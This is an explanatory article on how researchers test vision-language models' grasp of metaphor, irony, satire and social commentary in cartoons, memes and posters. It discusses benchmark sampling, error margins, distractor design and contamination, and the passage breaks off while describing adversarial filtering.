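# Testing vision-language models on satire, metaphor and social commentary in images

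## What non-literal meaning in an image is

An image's non-literal meaning is what it conveys beyond the objects and events it shows. Editorial cartoons, campaign posters, memes and satirical comics usually have such meaning. For about a decade, researchers have been building tests of whether AI models can identify it, drawing on older work in rhetoric and aesthetics about how pictures convey meaning.

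In an invented cartoon, a politician in a suit waters a potted plant while a real garden withers behind him. The plant has glossy, identical leaves because it is plastic, and its pot is labelled "reform". This is a literal description, which someone with no interest in politics could write. The non-literal meaning is that the politician spends his effort on a reform that exists only for show, while the things that needed his care decline. A reader has to infer his insincerity and the state of the country from the watering can, the label and the plants, because the drawing shows neither directly.

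Much of this meaning depends on small details. If the plastic plant were a living one, the complaint would be that he tends one pet project and neglects everything else. If the garden were healthy too, the drawing could be read as praise.

### Metaphor, metonymy and symbol

The cartoon works mainly by visual metaphor, which presents one thing as something from a different area of life. The target domain is the subject of the image, here governing. The source domain is the area from which the image takes properties to apply to that subject, here gardening. The mapping is the set of correspondences between the two domains. Watering corresponds to political effort, the plastic plant to a reform that looks healthy but cannot grow, and the garden to the country or its public services.

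In *Reflections on developing Multimodal Metaphor Theory into Multimodal Trope Theory*, Forceville (2023) breaks the reading of a metaphor into steps. The viewer notices two things from different domains that the image invites them to equate, decides which is the subject (A) and which is the source (B), and puts the result in the form "A is B". The viewer then uses the context, the maker's probable intention and general knowledge to decide which features carry over from B to A. Feelings about B usually carry over too. One of his examples is a Chinese newspaper cartoon about trade talks with the United States, in which the two sides sit at a table playing different games. Players of different games cannot agree on the rules, so the talks look doomed, and the frustration of such a match carries over to them.

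Contini (2020), in the encyclopedia entry *Metaphor (Visual)*, reports that Gerard Steen and his collaborators object to Forceville's first step because it assumes the viewer has already found the metaphor. They start from incongruity instead. An anti-smoking poster shows an open cigarette packet filled with bullets, and the viewer mentally puts the cigarettes back and associates them with the deadliness of the bullets. Contini also describes a stricter test from the philosopher Noël Carroll, who looks for things in one image that could not physically share a space. The poster fails this test because bullets fit in a cigarette packet, and the plastic-plant cartoon fails it because someone could stage and photograph the scene. Viewers can instead recognize the cartoon's metaphor from the label and the pointlessness of watering plastic.

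Metaphors also differ in how much of each domain is visible. *Blending Concepts* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test of image generators, distinguishes three types. In replacement, one domain is absent and the viewer infers it. In fusion, the two domains merge into a single object. In juxtaposition, both appear as separate objects. The plastic-plant cartoon is closest to replacement, because gardening fills the frame and only a man in a suit and one written word represent governing.

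An image can have a non-literal meaning without mocking anyone. Forceville describes a commercial for the Dutch Brain Foundation that uses a flowering dandelion as a metaphor for a healthy brain and a dandelion losing its seeds as a metaphor for a damaged one.

In metonymy, a thing stands for something else in the same domain. *A Computational Approach to Visual Metonymy* (Ghosh, Liu and Jiang, 2026) gives the example of a canvas and a paintbrush that bring an artist to mind when no artist is in the picture. A symbol stands for something by convention, as a flag does for a country or a rose for love. A rough way to tell the two apart is to imagine a viewer who knows the world but not the convention. That viewer could get from the brush to the artist after seeing painters at work, but could not get from the rose to love, however much they knew about roses.

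The border between metonym and symbol is unclear. A suitcase is a metonym for travel, but Forceville remarks that it is used this way in so many contexts that it is also a symbol. He leaves open where one category ends and the other begins. An image in Ghosh and colleagues' dataset is similarly hard to classify. It shows an elderly man, an hourglass and a child within the sand, and is meant to convey "age". The old man is a metonym because he belongs to the domain of ageing. The hourglass depends at least partly on a long pictorial convention, as a symbol does.

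### Irony, satire and social commentary

Irony is a gap between the judgement an image or caption appears to express and the one its maker intends. Forceville's fuller definition adds that the ironist echoes an earlier, serious judgement to show that it is false. *Detecting Sarcasm in Multimodal Social Platforms* (Schifanella, de Juan and colleagues, 2016) reproduces an Instagram post that complains of "rubbish weather" in Liverpool beneath a photograph of a beautiful day. Without the photograph, the words would read as an ordinary complaint. The plastic-plant cartoon echoes the politician's own publicity, which repeatedly presents him as nurturing reform.

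Satire is a purpose, and it can use any of these devices or none. In *A Definition of Satire (And Why a Definition Matters)*, Declercq (2018) argues that satire aims both to critique and to entertain, that the two aims interact, and that neither is merely a means to the other. By critique he means committed moral opposition to something the satirist regards as socially wrong, backed by some analysis of the wrong. An image's target is the person, group, institution or practice it criticises or praises, which is different from the target domain of a metaphor. Its stance is its attitude towards that target.

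Declercq tests the definition on awkward cases. Picasso's *Guernica* attacks the horror of war with grotesque exaggeration, but nobody should take it for entertainment, so it is not satire. Orwell's *1984* is satire even though it is hardly funny, because readers are also meant to enjoy its inventions. In one round of the BBC panel show *Mock the Week*, comedians saw a photograph of David Beckham handing a present to Sepp Blatter, then president of FIFA, and guessed what the initials B.S.I.P. stood for. One answer was "Bean Sprouts in Package?" The picture and its new caption may be funny, but they make no point about Blatter or anyone else, so they are not satire.

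Satire without metaphor is also common. *YesBut* (Nandy, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) collects two-panel drawings in which the second panel undercuts the first. In one, a phone displays a tender message, "wish you were here", and the sender turns out to be sitting on a toilet. Neither the phone nor the toilet stands for anything else, so the satire comes entirely from irony.

Whether that drawing is satire depends on the definition. Nandy and colleagues count it as satire because their working definition covers mocking people or society as well as criticising them. Declercq would ask what social wrong the drawing opposes, and even the best answer, perhaps how little effort it takes to show affection by text message, is weak. The disagreement affects test scores, because Nandy and colleagues ask models to sort 2,547 images into satirical and non-satirical, and a model using Declercq's definition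 would lose marks for calling this drawing non-satirical.

Social commentary is the loosest of these terms. It covers any image that takes a stance on how people live or are governed, whether or not it entertains. *Guernica* is one example. Another, also in Forceville's paper, is a UNICEF advertisement in which children stand like a firing squad as they photograph another child against her will. The advertisement uses a metaphor to criticize what the children are doing, but it isn't satire.

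The plastic-plant cartoon is metaphor, irony, satire and social commentary at once, and such overlap is normal. Forceville thinks most visual metaphors probably involve metonymy automatically, since a picture usually shows part of a thing to stand for the whole. He also warns analysts against forcing every meaningful element of an image into one device or another. Anyone who asks in a test which device an image uses has to expect more than one defensible answer.

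### What a reader has to do

Understanding such an image takes several abilities, and a reader can fail at any of them. *MemeBench* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) divides a full explanation of a meme into visual clues, identities, background knowledge and the reasoning that connects them. Its opening example is a meme of an ancient Chinese official holding an Oscar statuette. A model described the scene correctly but did not recognise the statesman Zhuge Liang mourning Zhou Yu, an episode known for its display of grief. It therefore missed that the Oscar was for acting and took the meme to be about political scheming.

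Wang and colleagues have a good reason to separate identity from knowledge. A famous character carries many associations, and a reader who can name him may still not know which one the meme relies on. A model could recognise Zhuge Liang but associate him with his military stratagems when the meme relies on something else.

Seeing what the plastic-plant cartoon shows is harder than it sounds, because the reader has to notice that the plant is artificial. Identifying the politician is easy as long as he is generic. If he has the features of a real minister, the reader must recognise the caricature and then recall which reform that minister has been promoting. The University of Leicester's *Political cartoons in the classroom* (2022) makes the same division for teachers. It separates visual literacy from contextual knowledge because cartoonists of every country and generation use similar techniques,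 which pupils can learn once, while the context changes with each cartoon.

The reader must also infer whom the image addresses, and how. Forceville regards genre as the most important guide. A reader who knows that the drawing is an editorial cartoon expects it to criticise someone in power. In a garden centre's catalogue, the same drawing would look like a confusing advertisement for plastic plants. People may also fully understand an image and still dislike it. In *The pragmatics of humor reception*, El Refaie (2011) studied how 25 young people responded to a *Daily Mail* cartoon about gay marriage and found that their enjoyment depended heavily on their background knowledge, values and attitudes. People tended to get angry when a cartoon threatened their sense of identity. A test should therefore not treat an answer about whether an image is amusing as evidence of understanding.

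### Models, benchmarks and their vocabulary

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. A benchmark is a fixed collection of test questions with a fixed way of scoring them, so that researchers can compare models with one another and with people. Its unit is the item: one image with one question and its scoring rule. An item on the plastic-plant cartoon might ask what the cartoonist is criticising and offer these options:

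- (a) Reform needs patience and daily care.
- (b) The politician tends a reform that is only for show and neglects what needs him.
- (c) The city spends too little on its parks.
- (d) Voters have lost interest in reform.

The answer key, meaning the answer or answers the benchmark counts as correct, is (b). The other three are distractors. A model that mistook the plant for a real one would tend to choose (a), and a model that interpreted the scene only literally would tend to choose (c).

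Chance level is the score to expect from random guessing, here 25%. For a yes-or-no question it is 50%, but a program can score higher by always giving the more common answer. In Nandy and colleagues' dataset, 1,463 of the 2,547 images are non-satirical, so a program that always answered "not satirical" would be right 57% of the time.

The human baseline is the score of people who take the same test as the models under stated conditions. Ghosh and colleagues wrote 2,000 four-option items about metonymic images. In the item with the hourglass, the correct answer was "age" and the wrong options were "recuperation", "contentment" and "disability". People scored 86.9% on the test. The best of nine models, InternVL3 78B, scored 65.9%, which is far above chance but 21 points below the human score. The newest models in that comparison were from Google's Gemini 2.5 series, a generation older than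 the best ones in Wang and colleagues' study. People disagreed with the answer key on roughly one item in eight, and some of those disagreements may be due to errors in the key.

Early tests required only a label. Schifanella and colleagues gathered posts that users had tagged as sarcastic on Instagram, Tumblr and Twitter, and trained programs to distinguish them from untagged posts. Hateful Memes (2020) was a similar test for hate. A correct label reveals little about why a model chose it, and researchers began to ask for more. In *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?*, Hessel, Marasović and colleagues (2022) had models match captions to *New Yorker* cartoons, pick the better caption and explain the joke. Nandy and colleagues (2024) asked models "Why is this image funny/satirical?", and Wang and colleagues (2026) checked free-form explanations of 1,253 memes against lists of about twelve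 required points each. In their survey of the field, *Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe this as a move from recognition to interpretation, with generating new humour as the next step. They add that the order is not strictly chronological, since recent benchmarks often mix the levels, and that getting better at labelling does not automatically make a model better at explaining.

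## Choosing the themes and the images

Someone who reports that a model scored 75% on a set of cartoons usually wants to draw a conclusion about cartoons in general. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test's questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of possible questions, so the score estimates how the model would do on all of them. The estimate is useful only if the researchers say which population they mean and choose images that resemble it. A benchmark's coverage is how well its images represent that population.

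Researchers rarely choose benchmark items at random. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmark papers, distinguishes targeted sampling, where researchers map out a range of tasks and pick items to cover it, from criterion sampling, where they keep every item in a larger collection that meets set rules. About 55% of the benchmarks used targeted sampling at least in part, and 46% used criterion sampling. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, cites the same review's finding that 27% relied partly on convenience sampling, or taking what is easy to get. It recommends that authors name the intended population before they treat a difference in scores as a difference in ability.

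Images with non-literal meaning differ in theme, image type, rhetorical device, tone and culture, and a model can be good with one kind and poor with another. The plastic-plant cartoon is a single-panel political drawing that uses metaphor and irony, has a hostile tone, and is easy to follow in any culture where plastic plants and distrust of politicians are common. A benchmark full of such drawings would reveal little about how a model handles health posters or Chinese internet memes.

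### From 20,150 images to 1,222

*II-Bench* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2024), a test of 1,434 six-option questions about what images imply, describes its image selection in enough detail to follow. The team began with 20,150 images, mostly from illustration websites. Its partial list of sources includes Pinterest, the entertainment site Bored Panda, the personal sites of the illustrators Davide Bonazzi and Asaf Hanuka, and a page of satirical drawings by Agim Sulaj, but no newspaper's cartoon archive.

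Software first compared the images pixel by pixel and removed copies and close variants, so that a picture reposted on many sites wouldn't count several times. People make memes by putting new words on an old photograph, so two memes with opposite meanings may differ only in their captions. The software could remove one of them as a duplicate, depending on its similarity threshold, which the paper doesn't give.

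Text-recognition software then measured how much of each image's area was text, and the team dropped images above a limit, again unstated. This filter keeps the test mainly visual and removes comic strips with a lot of dialogue, posters with long slogans and memes that are mostly caption. But area is only a rough guide to how much the words matter. The label "reform" takes up almost none of the plastic-plant cartoon, so the cartoon would easily pass the filter, yet without the label few readers could say what the politician is neglecting his garden for.

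Finally, people looked through the remaining images and discarded those that had no implied meaning or were of poor quality. Fewer than 2,000 images passed all three filters, and 1,222 reached the finished benchmark, about 6% of the original collection. Inspectors may have mistakenly discarded images whose meaning they missed, such as a cartoon about a scandal in a distant country. Because every remaining image was judged to have an implied meaning, the benchmark also doesn't penalize a model that finds a deep message in everything. *MetaCLUE* (2022), a set of advertisements for research on visual metaphor, is better in this respect. Annotators found metaphors in 5,061 of 8,480 symbolic advertisements, and the researchers kept the other 3,419, plus 3,000 literal ones, for contrast.

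Annotators assigned II-Bench's themes only after the filtering, and the procedure did not balance them. "Life" has 516 images (42%) and "society" has 408 (33%), followed by psychology with 127, art with 70, a residual category with 57, and environment with 44 (under 4%). The devices are also uneven. Metaphor appears in 955 images, more than three quarters, while the next most common device, symbolism, appears in 236. Irony and metonymy have no label. Annotators called the tone of 57% of the images neutral and only 29% negative, so most of II-Bench does not test satire.

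This skew affects the overall score, because questions about life and society make up three quarters of the test. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 73.9% overall and got 41 of the 51 environment questions right. If it had got all 51 wrong, its overall score would still have been about 71%.

II-Bench has no domain for politics, so the plastic-plant cartoon would presumably go under society. A later Chinese counterpart added politics and Chinese traditional culture. The II-Bench annotators also didn't label images by country or culture, so nobody can break the scores down that way.

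For *When 'Yes' Meets 'But'*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gathered 1,262 two-panel comics from Twitter and Pinterest into a benchmark called YesBut V2, which is separate from Nandy and colleagues' YesBut. Complaints about work make up 18% of the comics, and internet culture and technology make up 16%, while pets, health, shopping and holidays make up 3% or less each. None of the 15 categories is politics. The team removed offensive images and images with unclear meanings, which may have excluded some political satire.

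### Sampling error

Small categories produce unreliable scores even when the images are well chosen. Suppose a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly. If the questions are independent random draws, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the observed score and the model's score on the whole population, is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

and the 95% confidence interval is *p* ± 1.96 × SE. If researchers drew many such samples and computed the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the population score.

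OpenAI's GPT-4o got 39 of II-Bench's 51 environment questions right, or 76.5%. The 95% margin of error is about 12 points either way (1.96 × √(0.765 × 0.235 / 51) = 0.116), which gives a range of 65% to 88%. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 80.4% on the same questions, a difference of two correct answers. Liu and colleagues would have needed about 770 environment questions to bring the margin down to 3 points, and about 4,600 questions in total to do so for each of the six domains.

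The overall scores are much more precise. The best model in the original paper, Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max, scored 74.8% on 1,399 questions, with a margin of error of 2.3 points. The best open model, LLaVA-1.6-34B, scored 73.8%. Miller recommends comparing two models question by question when they are tested on the same questions, because models tend to get the same ones wrong and some of the noise cancels out. If these two models' results had a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error on the difference would still be about 2.3 points, so a one-point gap would be too small to show which model is better.

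The simple formula is also unreliable for small samples. The best human participant got all 51 environment questions right, and the formula then gives a margin of zero, which is too small for a test of 51 questions. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the formula on simulated data and found that with 100 questions its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula that is more accurate near 0% and 100%. Wilson's method gives 63% to 86% for GPT-4o's environment score and 93% to 100% for the perfect human score.

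Questions about the same image aren't independent either, since a model that misreads a drawing may get every question about it wrong. II-Bench has up to three questions per image, and its environment questions come from at most 44 images. If the answers for each image were always all right or all wrong, the margin would rise only from 11.6 to 12.5 points. This dependence matters more for *MetaphorStar* (2026), which used II-Bench's 1,222 images to produce 14,099 true-or-false questions, more than eleven per image, without adding any images. For such cases Miller gives a clustered standard error, which accounts for correlation between answers within a group. On one reading-comprehension test it was three times as large as the simple standard error.

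These margins cover only the chance variation from sampling pictures out of a population of similar ones, not bias in where the images came from. Adding ten thousand more images from Pinterest would shrink the interval but would not make the score a better guide to performance on newspaper cartoons.

### Cartoons, comics, posters and memes

The mix of image types in a test can change a model's score more than the mix of themes. The table gives the II-Bench results for GPT-4o and for people. The image counts add up to more than the benchmark's 1,222 images, apparently because some images have two type labels.

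| Image type | Images | GPT-4o | People (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 374 | 64.7% | 90.3% |
| Multi-panel comic | 311 | 76.9% | 90.8% |
| Meme | 269 | 81.2% | 89.6% |
| Poster | 111 | 78.2% | 88.4% |
| Single-panel comic | 90 | 72.1% | 92.3% |
| Painting | 89 | 66.3% | 93.6% |
| Logo | 59 | 80.3% | 92.3% |

GPT-4o would have trailed people by 8 points on a benchmark of memes alone and by 26 points on one of illustrations alone. That difference is far too large to be sampling error, though some of it may come from theme or difficulty, since nobody matched the two types of image on either.

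A single-panel cartoon fits everything into one frame, so the reader must find the odd detail, such as the glossy leaves of the plastic plant, and supply the rest of the story. A multi-panel comic spreads the story out, so the reader has to keep track of the characters and compare the panels. In the first panel of a comic from YesBut V2, a man watches a line labelled "learning curve" climb steadily. In the second, the curve has bent into a closed loop with him inside it. The reader needs both panels to understand the comic.

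In their 2026 survey, Liang and colleagues argue that current models largely process panels in isolation. They report that GPT-4o recognised the background of a manga panel 97.6% of the time but inferred the next panel only 64.3% of the time. However, more panels do not always make an item harder, as all four commercial models in II-Bench did better on multi-panel comics than on single-panel ones. A likely reason is that the second panel often shows a contrast that the reader of a single drawing has to infer, but with only 90 single-panel images, the difference could also be an accident of which images were selected.

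Posters usually sell something or campaign for something. In an advertisement, a logo or slogan tends to identify the subject, and the advertiser clearly favours its own product, so the viewer only has to work out which property of the depicted object applies to the product. Advertisements are therefore a convenient source of metaphors, but few of those metaphors are hostile to their subject.

To understand a meme, a reader has to know how people use its template. The photograph may have nothing to do with the meme's subject, so a reader who has never seen the template can describe the photograph accurately and still miss the joke. *MemeCap* (2023), a collection of 6,387 memes, therefore has separate captions for what the picture shows and what the poster means by it.

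Text inside the image also changes the task. In YesBut V2, 58% of the comics contain text. Liang and colleagues separated text that translates without loss from text whose humour depends on a particular language, such as a pun, and asked models to pick the right title and underlying message from four options each. GPT-4o chose the right title for 77.4% of comics without text, 88.7% of those with translatable text and 77.3% of those with language-dependent text. Evidently, only the translatable text helped it work out what a comic was about.

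For the underlying message, the effect of text depended on the model. LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a small open model, scored 71.1% on comics without text and 61.0% on those with language-dependent text. Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen2-VL-7B rose from 70.1% to 77.0%. Many of the comics contain Chinese, and Liang and colleagues think Qwen's better Chinese explains the difference. If so, the scores partly reflect how well a model reads Chinese.

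### Found and synthetic images

All the collections so far consist of found images, which people made for an audience and researchers gathered later. Chen and colleagues collected about 5,000 candidates from Pinterest with searches such as "visual metaphor" and "creative ads", and two of the researchers cut the set to about 1,600 by hand. Such searches favour images that somebody has already described as metaphorical, and will miss a subtle cartoon that its uploader filed under "gardening".

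Researchers can also generate images instead of collecting existing ones. Kundu, Shekhar and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Looking Beyond the Pixels*, did both for their dataset ImageMet, which has 2,177 synthetic images and 350 found ones. For the synthetic images, they took nouns that people find concrete and easy to picture, paired each with a typical adjective, and had GPT-4o complete a simile such as "the food is as costly as ...". They kept a simile only if the two things it compared were different enough. GPT-4o then turned each remaining simile into a description of a scene, from which Stable Diffusion generated an image.

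The intended meaning is set before the image is made, so nobody has to guess it, but the image may not convey it. Kundu and colleagues had people rate how well the image matched its simile in a tenth of the pairs. The average was 4.17 out of 5, compared with 4.53 for an existing dataset of figurative images with human-written text. The method also limits the subject matter. Satire needs a target, but similes built from concrete nouns produce subjects such as costly food, not ministers or scandals, and they express no point of view.

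Kundu and colleagues used the synthetic images only for training and validation. The test set consists of the 350 found images, which they collected with searches such as "metaphor" and "symbolism". Two annotators independently wrote a simile for each image, discussed their differences, and discarded the image if they could not agree. This split is sensible because it shows whether training on synthetic images improves performance on real ones. The improvement was only partial. After training, Qwen2-VL-7B identified the subject of a metaphor 51% of the time, up from 46%, and the shared property 53% of the time, up from 45%, but its accuracy on the source stayed at 45%. People scored 90% or more on all three.

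Synthetic images are easier to justify when the researcher wants to vary one thing and hold the rest constant. Ghosh and colleagues generated naturalistic and stylised images for each of 1,000 concepts. Found images almost never come in such pairs. InternVL3 78B did best on the stylised images and Qwen2.5-VL 72B on the naturalistic ones. *More Than Meets the Eye* (2026), a study of literal and idiomatic readings in eight models, found that greater visual realism was associated with a weaker grasp of symbolic meaning. Benchmarks of photographs and of line drawings may therefore rank the same models differently, even if the themes are identical.

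### Copyright and age

Cartoons and advertisements have owners. Liu and colleagues told their collectors to avoid sites that prohibit copying and redistribution, and then published the dataset. Following a site's terms doesn't guarantee the owner's permission, because people often post other people's work on sites such as Pinterest. Liang and colleagues report in their survey that researchers frequently scrape creative work without the creators' consent. Kundu and colleagues were more cautious and withheld the real advertisements in their test set, so other researchers cannot rerun the full test. Kundu and colleagues were themselves unable to compare their work with *MetaCLUE* and another metaphor dataset, because neither was publicly available.

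Publishing the images also risks contamination, where test images or answers end up in a model's training data. For example, *MetaphorStar* used GPT-4.1 to write questions from descriptions of II-Bench's images and their correct interpretations. A model that trains on those questions has seen II-Bench's pictures and something close to its answers.

Liu and colleagues tried to limit contamination by collecting recent images and writing new questions, and they tested some models without the images. But images that were new when II-Bench appeared in 2024 are now available to anyone training a model. New questions offer less protection when an image is famous. Benjamin Franklin's 1754 cartoon of a snake cut into pieces is attractive to a benchmark builder because it is long out of copyright, but many books and websites explain that it urged the American colonies to unite. A model could answer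 a new question about it from memory, without interpreting the image.

Liang and colleagues note that a model whose training ended before a news event cannot understand a meme about it. A low score on such memes may reflect the date of the training data more than the model's ability to interpret images. People also forget the context, so a human baseline measured in the week of the event may be higher than one measured two years later.

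Sometimes the context of an image changes rather than being forgotten. One of II-Bench's sample questions concerns a meme about the actor Brendan Fraser. According to the answer key, the meme shows that the public and the media overlook some celebrities as trends shift. Fraser won the Academy Award for Best Actor in 2023, and a viewer who knows him mainly from that could reasonably find the answer strange. Liang and colleagues recommend annotating each item with the background knowledge it requires. If these notes were also dated, researchers could check whether a model misinterpreted the picture or lacked information about the events behind it.

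## Writing multiple-choice and true-false questions

So that a program can mark the test, researchers usually write selection items, which ask the model to pick from a fixed set of answers. A correct pick shows that the model preferred the right reading to the wrong ones offered, but not that it could have produced that reading, or even that it would accept it. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *MemeQA* that when exactly one of four options is correct, a model only has to rank them and return the most plausible. They therefore made a second version of their test in which "none of the above" is sometimes the right answer.

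A model can be good at picking an image's meaning from a list of options but bad at writing it. *MetaphorStar* tested both skills on the same 50 images. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B picked the right meaning 72% of the time, but a model judge gave its written answers 1.56, the lowest mark in the comparison. The much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B picked correctly only 48% of the time but got 2.44 for its written answers. Some of the larger model's low mark may come from the judge or from badly formatted answers, since it is odd for a model to write worse than one from the same family that is less than a twentieth of its size. Even so, the multiple-choice scores would have been a poor guide to the written ones.

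### An item and its wrong answers

The distractors mostly determine what a selection item tests. The question and correct answer below would suit the plastic-plant cartoon in any benchmark, and each distractor contains one specific mistake.

What is the main point of this cartoon?

- (a) A man in a suit is watering a potted plant in front of a dying garden.
- (b) The politician is patiently nursing a reform that will revive the country.
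- (c) Voters fall for showy reforms and neglect the country's real problems.
- (d) People should look after the things that matter most.
- (e) The politician tends a reform that is only for show and neglects what needs him.

Option (a) is a literal description. It is true, and it is wrong only because the question asks for the main point, so a model that picks it has probably seen the scene and stopped there. (It may also have misread the question, which is why the wording matters.)

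Option (b) reverses the stance. A model will find it attractive only if it works out that the plant stands for a reform and the man for a politician, which is most of the metaphor, but mistakes the criticism for praise. The item can't show whether the model missed the irony or didn't notice that the plant is plastic. A separate question about whether the plant is alive would help distinguish these errors.

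A model that chooses option (c) recognizes that the reform is a sham and that real problems are getting worse, but it wrongly identifies the voters, who aren't in the picture, as the target.

The over-general moral, (d), is the hardest distractor to defend. Anyone who accepts (e) would probably also accept (d), and a thoughtful person might choose it. It counts as wrong only by the convention that the best answer is the most specific one the image supports. A careful writer would test the item on a few people and rewrite (d) if many of them picked it.

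One wrong answer reveals little because it may be a guess, but the pattern of errors over many items is more useful. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 such items wrong. If it was guessing at random on those, it would choose each of the four kinds of distractor about ten times. If it chose a reversed stance 25 times, it would appear to have trouble with stance in particular. This analysis is possible only if the writer records what is wrong with each distractor.

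### Borrowed and written distractors

The easiest way to create a distractor is to reuse the correct answer to a different image. In Hessel and colleagues' *New Yorker* matching task, the wrong captions come from other contests, so they are real jokes and their style doesn't reveal that they are wrong. But a model can reject a caption about a dentist because the drawing has no dentist in it, without understanding either joke. The ranking task in the same benchmark removes this shortcut by offering two captions for the same cartoon, though the correct answer then depends on people's taste in jokes.

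*Can Large Multimodal Models Uncover Deep Semantics Behind Images?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) also borrows distractors but selects them for difficulty. Its benchmark, DeepEval, has 1,001 cartoons from Pinterest, Google searches and the editorial cartoon site Cartoon Movement. For each cartoon, a model chooses a description, a title and a "deep meaning" from four options each. To find distractors for the meaning task, the researchers took the meanings annotators had written for other cartoons and used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, to rank them by how well they fit the cartoon. ChatGPT discarded any that were too close to the correct answer, and the researchers used the three best-fitting ones that remained. They chose title distractors the same way, except that they removed ambiguous ones by hand.

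The description distractors were made differently. ChatGPT kept the form of the correct description and swapped some of its nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs for unrelated ones. In one example, three queues of people labelled "Critic", "Talker" and "Doer" became three cats with varying numbers of toys.

| | Description | Title | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 96.5% | 55.0% | 63.1% |
| CogVLM | 72.8% | 45.1% | 32.2% |
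| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 53.9% | 35.1% | 25.7% |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 59.4% | 36.7% | 15.8% |
| People (100 questions per task) | 100% | 94% | 93% |

Scores fall between the first column and the last partly because the distractors get harder. A model can easily reject the cats, whereas the researchers used CLIP to choose wrong meanings that suited the picture. Yang and colleagues conclude from the fall that models can describe cartoons much better than they can interpret them. That is plausible, but a fair comparison would need equally tempting wrong answers in both tasks.

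InstructBLIP's score on meaning is well below the chance level of 25%, and blind guessing on 1,001 questions would almost never do that badly. The model may judge options by their superficial fit with the picture, in which case it would tend to choose distractors, which were selected for that fit. Another possible explanation is that many of its answers were unreadable and counted as wrong.

For II-Bench, Liu and colleagues had annotators write an explanation of what each image implies, then one to three questions about it, each with a correct answer and five distractors related to the nuances of the meaning. Annotators revised a question if it was too easy or if they disagreed about the answer, and repeated this until at least four of five independent reviewers agreed that the question was accurate, reasonable and difficult. This takes a lot of work, but it is the most direct way to get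 distractors like (b) and (c), which are about the image but wrong about it in one respect. It also means that the difficulty of II-Bench reflects what the reviewers thought would be difficult, which may differ from what is difficult for a model.

Six options also leave less to luck than four. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest, its score on questions with *n* options is

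*s* = *k* + (1 − *k*) / *n*, so *k* = (*s* − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*)

GPT-4V's raw scores on II-Bench and DeepEval's meaning task are close, at 65.9% and 63.1%, but this formula corrects them to 59% and 51%. The correction is rough because models seldom guess at random. They can often eliminate one or two options, and they can also score below chance, as InstructBLIP did on DeepEval's meaning task, where its corrected score is −12%.

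For YesBut V2, Liang and colleagues had GPT-4 draft each comic's underlying message, or moral, including what the comic satirises and what one can learn from it, and annotators corrected the draft. GPT-4 also wrote plausible but incorrect morals as distractors, which people then checked. The researchers told it to match the correct moral in length and style, a sensible precaution because a correct answer that is longer or more careful than its distractors is easy to spot.

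The results show no sign that the test favours OpenAI's models, although GPT-4 wrote most of it and the correct answers might resemble those models' own phrasing. GPT-4o, LLaVA-OneVision-72B and Qwen2-VL-72B scored within half a point of one another on morals, at about 80%. GPT-4, given another model's captions instead of the comics, scored 61.9%, below Meta's Llama3-70B at 67.4% under the same conditions.

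YesBut V2 expands YesBut, a dataset of 349 comics that some of the same researchers published in 2024. Nandy and colleagues' dataset is also called YesBut but has different tasks, so scores on it can't be compared with scores on YesBut V2's moral and title tasks.

Even tasks that look the same may not be comparable. DeepEval and YesBut V2 both ask for the meaning of a drawing, offer four options, and average the results over three wordings of the question. LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 25.7% on the first and 71.6% on the second. The drawings differ as well as the distractors, so the distractors can't explain the whole 46-point gap. Still, readers would conclude that the model understood nothing if they saw only the DeepEval result, or that it understood most of the drawings if they saw only the YesBut V2 result.

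### MemeQA and adversarial filtering

Nguyen and colleagues wanted to know whether and how a model works out a meme's meaning. They had annotators write a paragraph on each of 950 English-language memes from Facebook, explaining the steps from the picture to its meaning. One meme uses the "Woman Yelling at a Cat" template, with "Anti-Maskers" written under the furious woman and "God" under a cloud shaped like a cat. The reader has to notice these details and know that the template mocks the woman for overreacting and that Covid-19 kills people. The reader can then infer that God is laughing at the anti-maskers, and from this that the meme criticises them for ignorantly risking their lives.

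The annotators extracted seven aspects of understanding from each paragraph: visual cues, background knowledge, targets, the action towards each target (such as criticising or praising), the sentiment towards it, intermediate conclusions, and the meme's intent. Each aspect has its own type of question. Two more types ask for a target together with the sentiment or action towards it. The last two remove a word from a sentence about the intent or an intermediate conclusion and ask the model to fill the gap. The final dataset has 9,031 questions across these eleven types.

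In six of the types, any number of the four options may be correct, from none to all, and the model must select exactly the right set. There are 16 possible answers, so chance is about 6%. High scores are hard for people too. Someone who judged each option correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, would get all four right only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). People scored 65.3% on the questions about targets, compared with 97.9% on the ordinary four-option questions about intent. A model could therefore understand a meme fairly well and still score low on questions that allow several correct options.

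The initial distractors were mostly borrowed from other memes, with antonyms for the gap-filling questions. Qwen2-VL answered about 90% of these questions correctly. The researchers had reasoned that another meme's intent would almost always be wrong for this one, which was true, but it was also obviously wrong. To make the questions harder they used adversarial filtering, which Zellers and colleagues introduced in 2018 for a test of common sense in text. It works as a loop:

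1. Qwen2-VL, in the role of discriminator, looks at each meme and answers its questions.
2. If it gets a question wrong, the question stays as it is.
3. If it gets a question right, a second model, the generator, supplies a new set of distractors.
4. The loop repeats until Qwen2-VL's score settles or the number of rounds reaches a limit.

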